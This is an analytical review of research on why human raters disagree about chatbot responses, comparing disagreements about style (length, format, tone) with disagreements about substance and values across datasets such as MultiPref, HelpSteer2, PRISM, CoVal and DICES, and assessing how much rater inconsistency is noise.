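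When a request is underspecified, raters can disagree about what the user asked for, not just about style. For example, one rater wanted the chatbot to behave like a database server, while another was content with a description of a server. A clarifying question to the user might resolve this disagreement, but better formatting wouldn't. The rating task may also cause some of the disagreement, since the prompts came mostly from real conversations and raters were usually judging a request written by someone else, who presumably knew what they meant.

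Complexity is harder to classify as style or substance. In HelpSteer2's guidelines, it means difficult vocabulary and sentence structure, which is style. In the taxonomy, it means how much expertise a response assumes and how deeply it covers the technical side of a question. That is partly substance, because a deeper answer includes claims that a simpler one leaves out. Raters who disagree about complexity may also be guessing differently about who is asking, since a physics student and a curious teenager could ask about Schrödinger's cat in the same words.

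The same doubt applies, less strongly, to verbosity. The long answer about necklaces gives advice on how to choose, while the short one mostly leaves the choice to the user. A rater who preferred the long answer may have liked the advice, and might have been just as happy with a short answer that recommended silver.

A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the published percentages give only a range for how many disagreements involve style. The ranges below assume that the 75% refers to the four style causes plus underspecified tasks, and that it holds for each dataset. In MultiPref, for example, underspecified tasks account for 20% of disagreements, so at least 55% must have a style cause. The upper limit is 82%, the sum of the four style rows.

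| What counts as style | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, format, aesthetic taste and complexity | 55–82% | 53–100% |
| Verbosity, format and aesthetic taste | 45–72% | 44–98% |
| Verbosity and format only | 38–58% | 44–76% |

Most disagreements involve style as the researchers define it. If complexity is not counted as style, the share could be anywhere from slightly under half to well over half, even before allowing for sampling error. If "factors such as" also covered refusals, the lower limits in the first row would fall to 38% and 44%, the figures for verbosity alone.

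If one answer is three times as long as the other and also wrong, the pair may be labeled both "verbosity" and "errors". The published frequencies don't show how many disagreements style alone caused, so even a high figure for style would show only that it was among the causes.

### Whose reasons are these?

The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of each disagreement from the two responses and the raters' conflicting verdicts. The researchers' agreement with one another shows that they applied the categories in a similar way, but not that the raters had these reasons.

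This method probably favours style as an explanation for disagreement. The difference between 356 words and 53, or between a numbered list and a set of headings, is obvious, while a questionable assumption in the fourth paragraph is much easier to miss. Nearly every pair of responses also differs somewhat in length, so if a rater rejected a long answer for its content, a researcher could reasonably but wrongly have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

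The raters' own explanations would be a useful check. For the later HelpSteer3 dataset, NVIDIA has published up to three individual verdicts on each pair of responses, each with the rater's brief explanation, so a researcher could compare the explanations of raters who preferred opposite responses. The comparison would miss the strongest disagreements, which NVIDIA filtered out, and raters may have repeated their guidelines when explaining their choices.

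The verdicts may also reflect raters' tastes less than the phrase "individual predilections" implies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences. They cite six decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, formed preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or understood the same question differently. A rater might pick the longer answer on Monday because it looks thorough and the shorter one on Tuesday because they are tired. That rater has made no mistake but has no stable taste in length. The taxonomy has no category for such passing preferences. Telling them from stable ones requires many verdicts from the same person, or asking the same question twice.

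There is little independent evidence that style divides people more than content. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared texts that language models had written in imitation of a particular author. They judged which text had the better content and which was closer to the author's style. They agreed more about content, and the paper concludes that style preferences are more subjective. But two people who like the same kind of writing can still disagree about which text is closer to an author's style.

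### Disagreements about values

None of the taxonomy's ten categories covers a response's moral or political position, such as support for compulsory voting. The researchers built the list from the disagreements they found, so the absence of such a category suggests that plain political disputes were rare in their samples. It is little evidence of how people would react to responses that took opposing sides.

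Most of the prompts would not have produced responses that take a side. The researchers chose these datasets because their prompts come mainly from real conversations with chatbots, which include everyday requests such as one for a bean recipe. HelpSteer2's prompts are especially mild. Wang and colleagues sampled them evenly from about 1,000 topics, removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, and told raters to flag unsafe content.

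NVIDIA also deliberately made the HelpSteer2 responses differ in style. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, and some were generated with randomly chosen targets for attributes such as verbosity. When two responses differ a lot in length but little in politics, raters could disagree mostly about length even if their tastes vary more over politics.

Some of the disagreements categorised as refusals seem to be about values. In the example about Latinos, which Zhang and colleagues label "refuse vs. refuse", one response says that Latinos, like everyone else, are capable of both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and says that Latinos are not privileged. Raters may have disagreed about which refusal was more polite, but the two responses also take different positions on a contested social question. Likewise, raters who disagreed over the pet example may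 have different views on whether it is ever right to hit an animal. The label shows that a response declined, but not whether raters objected to its tone, its decision or its view.

The share of disagreements involving refusals also varied most between datasets. At least 20% of MultiPref's diverging pairs involved a refusal, compared with 4% to 8% of HelpSteer2's. The prompts are the most likely explanation, since some of MultiPref's come from an Anthropic dataset in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The datasets also used different chatbots and raters, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a modest number of contentious prompts can change what people disagree about, and that style's large share of the disagreements partly reflects how few such prompts there were.

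## What do PRISM's ratings show about moral and political conversations?

Everyday requests give raters few moral or political positions to disagree about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people from around the world to talk to chatbots about their values and about controversial issues, and to rate the responses. On these subjects, people tended to rate reasoned, many-sided answers higher and refusals lower. They also differed widely over whether a chatbot should reflect their values. But almost every response had only one rater, so PRISM contains little direct evidence of how much people disagree over the positions chatbots take.

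### How the conversations worked

The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, spoke English and came from the crowdwork site Prolific. They filled in a survey in late 2023, and 1,396 of them went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each participant was supposed to have two conversations of each type:

- Unguided: about anything at all.
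- Values guided: about something important to them or that represented their values, such as work, religion, family or politics.
- Controversy guided: about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

These instructions changed what people talked about. Abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict came up more in controversy-guided conversations, while recipes and travel were typical of unguided ones. "Values guided" is a loose label, since looking for a job was among the characteristic topics of those conversations.

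The participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, so their participants were freer to follow personal taste than NVIDIA's raters were.

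The researchers also told the models to keep their responses to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't affect the scores. A pairing like the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces was therefore unlikely in PRISM, so the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had much less chance to affect the ratings. But some models exceeded the limit, and longer responses still scored higher.

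### What people want in general

Participants rated the same attributes in three ways. In the survey, they rated how important each attribute was in a chatbot generally, which gives their stated preferences. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening response had performed on each attribute, and then how important each attribute had been in choosing that response over the others. These last two sets of ratings concern their contextual preferences, which are their reactions to actual responses.

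| Attribute | What it means | Importance in general: mean (standard deviation) | Importance in choosing a response: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpful and relevant to the request | 89.4 (14.4) | 82.5 (20.0) |
| Factuality | Factual and informative | 88.7 (16.2) | 79.3 (21.0) |
| Fluency | Well written and coherent | 86.7 (16.3) | 82.5 (18.5) |
| Safety | Safe, with no risk of harm to anyone | 80.2 (25.2) | 72.1 (27.8) |
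| Diversity | Summarises several viewpoints | 75.7 (20.0) | 66.0 (26.5) |
| Creativity | Creative and inspiring | 69.6 (22.1) | 62.1 (27.1) |
| Values | Reflects the participant's values or cultural perspective | 54.3 (26.3) | 66.9 (27.2) |

Nearly everyone wanted a chatbot to be helpful, factual and well written. They did not agree on whether it should reflect their values, and their answers formed a rough bell curve around the middle of the scale.

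This disagreement is about whether values matter, not which values. Two people who answered 100 might want opposite answers on abortion, while two who answered 10 might hold opposite views on it but agree that a chatbot should stay out of the issue.

The other wishes that 332 participants described in their own words give some idea of the views behind the scores. Many wanted a chatbot to be neutral or unbiased, and some wanted it to challenge their opinions. One asked for sensitivity to indigenous views and another for a chatbot that would "reflect Western cultural norms". The last two disagree about which values a chatbot should have, but a participant with either view could have given the values question the same high score.

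The difference in spread is also partly due to the scale stopping at 100. The average of 89.4 for helpfulness limits the standard deviation to about 31, even if everyone answers either 0 or 100, while the average of 54.3 for values allows up to about 50. The actual spreads were similar as a share of these maximums, at 47% for helpfulness and 53% for values. People clearly agreed that helpfulness is important, but the scale left little room to show how much they differed over how important it is.

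Participants disagreed about safety almost as much as about values, although safety's average score was much higher. In written comments, a few participants described existing safety measures as political censorship, so they may have given safety a low score without wanting anyone to come to harm.

People often mentioned style when describing their ideal chatbot. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords and found words about tone in 25.5% of PRISM survey records but only 3.6% of HelpSteer2 raters' reasons for their choices. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM records and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe a chatbot's "personality traits" and NVIDIA told its raters to focus on substance. Still, both tone and fairness seem to matter more to people in general than one would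 guess from the HelpSteer2 explanations.

### Why people chose the responses they did

Values were the only attribute that scored higher as a reason for choosing a response than as a general wish. One explanation is that two thirds of the conversations were meant to be about values or controversies, where a response's values matter more. Another is that participants could mark an attribute as not applicable after a conversation, which removed some cases where values played no part. The two questions also used different scales, one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the other from "very unimportant" to "very important".

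The reasons participants gave for their choices are hard to trust. Participants who thought their favourite response was well written also tended to say they chose it for that reason, and the same was true of most other attributes. This could be a halo effect, with participants repeating their praise rather than recalling why they chose the response. Safety was an exception, since people often judged a response safe without giving that as a reason for choosing it. Participants' general preferences were only weakly related to the reasons they gave later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may not know their own preferences in the abstract, or that the models or topics may have given them no chance to act on those preferences.

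A more basic problem is that participants rated these attributes only for the response they liked best. Estimating a taste weight requires knowing how much two responses differ on an attribute, and PRISM has no values ratings for the losing responses. The values question also measures how well a response fits the participant, not what position it takes, so a supporter and an opponent of abortion could each give 95 to a response that agreed with them. Researchers could label the positions themselves because PRISM includes the full conversations. They would still have to infer most participants' politics, since the survey asked about religion but not political leaning.

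Participants also commented on each conversation in their own words, and seldom mentioned values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons given in comments on values-guided and controversy-guided conversations only. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of these comments, factual accuracy in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and agreement with the participant's values in 11.4%.

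Yao and colleagues then checked whether people mentioned values more often when the responses differed more in values. For each conversation, they compared the chosen response with a rejected one on a standard set of basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. In the quarter of pairs that differed least, 5.7% of comments mentioned values. The share rose to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the differences grew. They conclude that people choose responses mainly for their general quality, even on contentious subjects.

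The 11.4% measures how often participants brought up values unprompted in their comments, and values probably influenced more choices than that. Kirk and colleagues asked what an ideal conversation would look like and what was missing, not why participants had preferred one response. Someone who agrees with an answer about abortion may just call it factual or helpful. Basic values are also different from positions, since two responses could both appeal to fairness and reach opposite conclusions about abortion.

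### Length, lists and refusals

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether surface features of a response could predict its score. They fitted a linear regression to 30,049 opening responses to estimate each feature's effect while holding the others fixed.

| Feature of the response | Estimated change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
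| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Contains a line break | −10.8 |
| Phrase such as "As an AI language model" | −2.3 |
| Names the model or its maker | −3.6 |
| Refusal phrase | −9.0 |

The positive figure for lists is misleading on its own because a list, as the researchers define it, contains line breaks. The two effects add up to −3.6. Participants liked lists better than other responses with line breaks, but they rated a single paragraph of the same length higher than either.

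The figure for refusals could cover both refusing to help with a request and declining to take a side on abortion, because Kirk and colleagues give "I don't hold personal opinions" as an example of a refusal phrase. They also give it as an example of a phrase that reminds users they are talking to an AI. Refusals were probably more common in response to difficult prompts, which might have received lower-scoring answers anyway, and the regression doesn't adjust for the prompt.

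Another result doesn't by itself show that participants disliked refusals. In the 9% of conversations in which at least one model refused, participants chose a response that didn't refuse 73% of the time. If one response in four is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time. The 73% figure would show a dislike of refusals only if several models often refused the same prompt.

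Together, the seven features explain about 6% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.056). Predicting scores from them would give a typical error only about 3% smaller than guessing the average every time, so participants weren't simply scoring by a strong, shared preference for certain kinds of formatting.

A low R² is compatible with a lot of disagreement about style. The other 94% of the variance includes aspects of style that the researchers didn't measure, such as warmth and clarity, as well as accuracy, differences between prompts and noise. It also reflects how people use the slider, since some rate everything generously and others strictly. And the regression gives each feature one effect for everybody, as the style control in *WorldPM* did, so opposite tastes in lists would cancel out and add nothing to R².

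### Reasoning and nuance

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, studied qualities that ought to matter more when people discuss contentious subjects. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to show reasoning, nuance, compassion, respect, toxicity and other traits. Reasoning means making specific, well-argued points, and nuance means including several points of view. The two were so closely correlated (about 0.9) that the researchers combined them into one score from 0 to 1.

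Reasoning and nuance predicted participants' scores better than any other quality, especially in controversy-guided conversations. An increase of 0.1 in the combined score for reasoning and nuance raised the odds that a response would come top by about 8% in unguided conversations, 14% in values-guided ones and 16% in controversy-guided ones. These figures are lower than the published 12%, 27% and 33% because Kyrychenko and colleagues took a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 1, but effects on odds multiply. For controversy-guided conversations, the coefficient is 1.453, so the increase is e^(0.1 × 1.453) − 1 ≈ 0.16. Personal stories lowered a response's chances in all three types of conversation, perhaps because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to draw on.

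The analysis adjusts for differences between the models but not for response length. Even with a limit of about 50 words, responses that give reasons are likely to be longer than those that don't, and refusals usually contain little reasoning. Raters' apparent preference for reasoning may therefore partly reflect a preference for fuller answers or a dislike of refusals.

Nuance, like hedging, is hard to classify as style or substance. People who prefer an answer that sets out both sides may find it better argued, or they may think a chatbot shouldn't take sides, which is a view about what the answer should assert.

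Participants who scored above 50 on the survey question about wanting a chatbot to reflect their values rewarded reasoning and nuance less than those who scored below 50. The difference was about a quarter of the average effect (0.29 against 1.22, on the logarithm of the score), so both groups probably liked reasoning but gave it different weight. The gap between white and non-white participants was about the same size.

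People may differ more over curiosity, which here means asking questions to understand someone better. On average it lowered scores slightly (−0.16), but the effect was 0.22 higher among those who wanted a chatbot to reflect their values. One group was therefore roughly indifferent to questions that lowered the other's scores. Perhaps people who want a chatbot to share their perspective are happier to be asked about it, though the researchers didn't test this. They found no clear differences in how much the groups liked compassion or respect.

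In controversy-guided conversations, toxic (rude or unreasonable) responses scored lower on average but were more likely to be rated highest. This could happen if some people enjoyed bluntness and others hated it. Participants whose own prompts were toxic gave toxic responses relatively higher scores, which fits this explanation. But the lower average could also come partly from the use of logarithms, which treats a drop from 10 to 1 as equal to a drop from 100 to 10 and so gives extra weight to very low scores.

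### Different models for different subjects

The model that ranked highest for planning a holiday did not necessarily rank highest for discussing abortion. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with a method related to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. It works like an endless tournament in which the current champion faces a random challenger, and its chance of being replaced is how often participants preferred that challenger to it. The models that spend the most time as champion rank highest.

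Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Claude 2's reluctance to take sides may be part of the reason. When one participant asked whether Donald Trump should go to jail, two versions of Claude gave the same reply, that they had no personal opinion, and the participant scored the two replies 33 and 32. When another participant asked whether trans women should compete in women's professional sport, the two versions again gave identical replies, saying that there were reasonable arguments on several sides but not giving any. Those replies scored 5 and 6. Neither answer took a position or had enough detail to be nuanced. These are only two participants, however, and Zephyr and Claude 2 differed in many other ways.

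A change in ranking between subjects shows that what people liked on average depended on the subject. It doesn't show disagreement between people, since the same participants held all three types of conversation. Differences between groups of participants would be more relevant, and some look large. Llama 2's smallest version fell seven places among the 60 participants born in Asia, for example, and Mistral rose seven among the 118 born in Africa. But shifts like these could easily be chance in groups this small, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

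In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being chosen when it appeared with three other models picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still usually preferred another model. They might have had different tastes, or the popular model might have given a poor answer to that prompt.

### One rater per conversation

PRISM rarely shows how two people reacted to the same response, because participants wrote their own prompts (7,811 different ones in 8,011 conversations) and scored only the responses to those. Among 68,371 scored responses, Kirk and colleagues found just 40 cases in which different people scored an identical response to an identical prompt. In these cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one person scored identical responses, usually side by side, the average gap was only 6 points, although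 *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases with gaps of 15 to 90 points.

One of the shared prompts was "Does God exist?" Fourteen people asked this, half of them religious. Three of the fourteen got the one-word answer "yes" and scored it 71, 17 and 17. The scores may reflect belief, with one believer pleased and two atheists displeased. Even on this question, though, the disagreement could be about style, because anyone, whatever their faith, might have wanted more than one word.

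Scores also varied widely in conversations where values could not have been at stake. Eight people who said hello and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. Much of this variation must come from differences in how people use the slider. Kirk and colleagues point out that correcting for these differences could remove real information, because someone who scores everything low may be a strict rater or may belong to a community whose views none of the models reflect.

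Another way to look for individual differences is to train a chatbot on each person's ratings and see whether that person prefers it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back two years later for a blind comparison. People preferred models trained on PRISM to the original model, but a model adapted to their own ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's. Tastes may be largely shared, or about 50 ratings per person, spread over different prompts, may be too few to learn an individual's tastes from. Training on PRISM also made the answers wordier, which suggests that the 50-word limit hadn't fully removed the influence of length.

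Measuring disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had about nine Americans read and score each of 100 pairs of responses from PRISM. The reliability of a single person's score was 0.24, on a measure similar to weighted kappa. This means that only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between responses that people agreed on. The rest came from personal taste, slider habits and noise, which can't be separated in PRISM itself when a response has only one score. But Broukhim and colleagues used only unguided conversations, to avoid controversial material, so their figure applies to requests much like those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It doesn't show how much people would disagree about the same answer on a subject like abortion.

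## Where do people part when many of them judge the same value-laden answer?

PRISM's participants mostly rated answers that nobody else saw, so their ratings rarely show whether two people would disagree about the same answer on abortion. Other researchers have had many people judge the same sensitive text. Their participants disagreed about substance, especially about whether a chatbot should take a side and whether it should help with a risky request. They also disagreed about how human a chatbot should sound, which is largely a matter of style. None of these researchers directly compared disagreement about substance with disagreement about style.

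### What people want from a particular answer

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI based the prompts on parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and chose parts where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate responses. They then rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria.

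OpenAI first compared participants' judgments with its Model Spec by having a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants weren't necessarily divided on these subjects, since nearly all of them might, for example, have wanted a chatbot to be more relaxed about sexual content than the Spec allows. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research.

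The criteria show more about what people wanted. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, after removing unclear or irrelevant ones. On average, each prompt had 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. The table sorts the criteria for two of their examples. In the first, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In the second, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

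| Prompt | Criteria | Average rating | Style or substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cite data, past examples or foreign experience (4 criteria) | For | Substance |
| | Explain the idea's origins; discuss the incentive to work; consider a payment that covers only essentials; keep to economics | For | Substance |
| | Give both sides so that the user can decide; weigh both sides to reach a conclusion; stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | For | Substance |
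| | Take a clear, one-sided stance | Against | Substance |
| | Hint that poorer people are lazy | Against | Substance |
| Hiring | Warn of legal risks; avoid sexist stereotypes; describe the business advantages of women leaders; name successful women | For | Substance |
| | State a clear moral objection | For | Substance |
| | Keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone | For | Mostly style |
| | Help as long as the advice is legal; suggest advertising for men only; suggest paying men more | Against | Substance |

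Only one of these 22 criteria is mainly about style. A third example, on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, has 13 criteria. One of them, a request for simple analogies, is plainly about style, and two others combine a respectful tone with a refusal to praise or condemn. People therefore seem to talk mostly about substance when they describe a good answer to a sensitive question. But Hitzig and colleagues chose these examples, and participants saw six ready-made criteria, which may have steered their own suggestions towards substance. People can also care a great deal about substance and still agree on it.

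Some of the criteria conflict. On basic income, under one criterion the chatbot should leave the conclusion to the user, while under another it should weigh both sides "in order to come to its conclusion", which apparently means the chatbot's own. On hiring, participants favoured both a moral objection and a non-judgmental tone. A calmly worded objection might satisfy everyone whose concern is scolding, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't judge the manager at all, because that disagreement is about substance.

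The examples don't show how many people were on each side, because they give only the sign of the average rating. Suppose 17 people rate "take a one-sided stance". If all of them give it −1, the average is −1. If ten give it −6 and seven give it 6, the average is also about −1. The first group hardly cares and the second is deeply divided, but both would appear in the table as "against".

Hitzig and colleagues don't report whether ratings varied more for criteria about style or for those about substance. Their data could help a researcher answer this by labeling each criterion as style or substance, then comparing how widely ratings spread or how often raters fell on opposite sides of zero. Only the ready-made criteria would be useful, because participants never saw the criteria each other wrote. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the fifteen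 criteria on a typical prompt were rated by only one person.

### What four criteria leave out

Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into a score for any new response. Each criterion that the response meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest possible score. Opposite ratings of a criterion cancel out here too. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average.

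They also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, using a language model with human review to merge similar criteria and keep up to four highly rated ones that don't conflict. This makes the criteria much easier to use, since no response could satisfy contradictory demands, but it also removes some of the best evidence of disagreement. The four criteria for the hiring prompt concern legal risks, stereotypes, business advantages and advertisements for men only. They omit both the moral objection and the non-judgmental tone, although participants favoured each on average. For basic income, the short version includes the request that the chatbot let users form their own conclusion, but not the request that the chatbot reach one itself. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

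The scores were tested against rankings by 982 people, who each ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a pool of 140. The three were the favourite from the first study and two rewritten versions of it. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, matching it on 75% of pairs with the full criteria and 76% with the short version.

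The gap between these figures gives a rough idea of how divided people were. Suppose the same share of raters, p, takes the majority's side on every pair, and the scores pick that side 75.5% of the time. If they match individuals 61% of the time, then

0.755p + 0.245(1 − p) = 0.61

and p is about 0.72. Someone who always guessed the majority's choice would therefore still be wrong about an individual more than a quarter of the time. Raters were more divided than this if the scores did best on the most lopsided pairs, as seems likely. The dissent could be about style, substance or neither, since the rewrites changed both and some choices between such similar responses must have been close to arbitrary.

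### Whether an answer is safe

Raters also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

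In the smaller set, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could facilitate serious harm, incited hatred, contained misinformation or engaged with a controversial topic. One "yes" was enough to make the overall verdict unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. The crowd's majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of conversations, including 30% where the expert judged the reply unsafe and the majority did not. The experts write the guidelines for such work, so they may have applied company policy more strictly rather than expressed different values.

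None of the questions in DICES concerns length or tone, so the dataset can't show whether style divides people more than substance. It includes the answers to each question, but Aroyo and colleagues report mainly the overall verdicts, which don't show whether politics divided raters more than misinformation did. When they compared ethnic groups, the group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed with one another most on a measure of reliability, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

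In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), raters couldn't disagree about a response's length, formatting or warmth because they saw no responses. The study showed 100 Americans the same 150 prompts and asked them to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each. They then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100.

Raters still disagreed, most of all about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. In one divisive prompt, the user asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A nursing student or someone in crisis could send that message, so raters may have disagreed because they pictured different users, not because they held different values. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so the amount of disagreement is weak evidence of how much raters would disagree in ordinary use.

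Raters' traits, such as age, politics and empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in how harmful they found the prompts, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Together they explained about 31%. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings on average, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so they were bound to explain much of the variation. Even so, knowing someone's politics would help little in predicting how harmful they found a given request.

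### Whether an answer takes sides

People's politics matter more when they judge political answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 language models answer 30 contested questions and asked Americans which way the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 250 for each model and question pair.

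*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed more than one might expect. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One such answer called for abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

The parties disagreed more about how slanted the answers were. In Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, which includes results from late summer 2025, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did. Each party also rated the quality of answers slanted towards its own side higher than the other party did. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than answers slanted either way.

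A single taste weight can't describe this pattern, because a Democrat who likes neutral answers best would want a left-leaning answer to move right and a right-leaning one to move left. On average, then, the two parties don't simply want opposite things, but they may disagree about where neutral is. An answer that looks balanced to a Democrat may look left-leaning to a Republican.

The preference for neutrality may also be partly a halo effect. People may be less likely to notice slant in an answer they agree with, so they may have called some answers neutral just because they agreed with them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers told models to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans. But the instruction also changed the wording. Harrison reports that neutral answers more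 often contained words such as "complex" and "careful", so people may have liked the cautious phrasing as well as the balance.

### What people ask for in their own words

Ratings show only how people react to the text in front of them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal chatbot. They checked each one for about 50 values and recorded whether the participant wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

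| Value | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety restrictions | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Among the values that more than 100 people mentioned, seeming human was the most divisive. A third of those who mentioned it opposed it, compared with 23% for safety restrictions. This is some evidence that people disagree about style at least as much as about substance, since many of those in favour only wanted a warmer or less robotic tone. But the disagreement was also partly about substance, since a few people wanted the chatbot to be a friend and some opponents feared that it would "replace human relationships".

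Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale didn't count requests for brevity or particular language styles separately, so their figures can't settle the comparison. The figures are also approximate, since two people who independently coded a tenth of the instructions reached a kappa of 0.49. The instructions averaged only about 40 words, so participants may have cared about things they didn't mention.

People who seemed to agree about truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted all sides of a question, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. Two people could therefore both ask for the truth and still disagree about the same answer on vaccines. One PRISM participant dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

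Participants who opposed bias similarly disagreed about what counts as bias. One objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another to a "woke/liberal" one. Both wanted a neutral chatbot, but a change that made it seem more neutral to one might make it seem less neutral to the other.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

Disagreement is worth interpreting only if the ratings reflect something stable. Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating or badly designed questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for noise by checking whether each rater's own ratings were consistent.

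PRISM found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these, or 20%. The published average gap of 23.7 points is hard to reconcile with this, because if 80% of the gaps were under 15 points, the other 20% would have to average about 60. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

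The researchers examined 44 cases in which ratings were inconsistent even though the exchanges were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The non-attitudes included all the cases with generic content, such as greetings, while most of the value-laden cases were constructed preferences. The researchers used the content to classify the cases, so this difference doesn't show that people have firmer opinions about values. For example, they treated an erratic rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

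They also used PluriHarms to test whether people respond to wording rather than meaning. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Some of the inconsistency may have been reasonable, since the prompts in one pair both asked how to reverse-engineer an app but only one ruled out exploiting it. When one prompt was clearly worse than the other, people rated the milder one as worse by more than 15 points only 8% of the time.

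When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But strict raters may look more reliable than they are, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Verdicts on borderline prompts are also easy to overturn. If the lenient raters sincerely thought the prompts less harmful, removing them would discard a point of view, much as NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer2 may have done.

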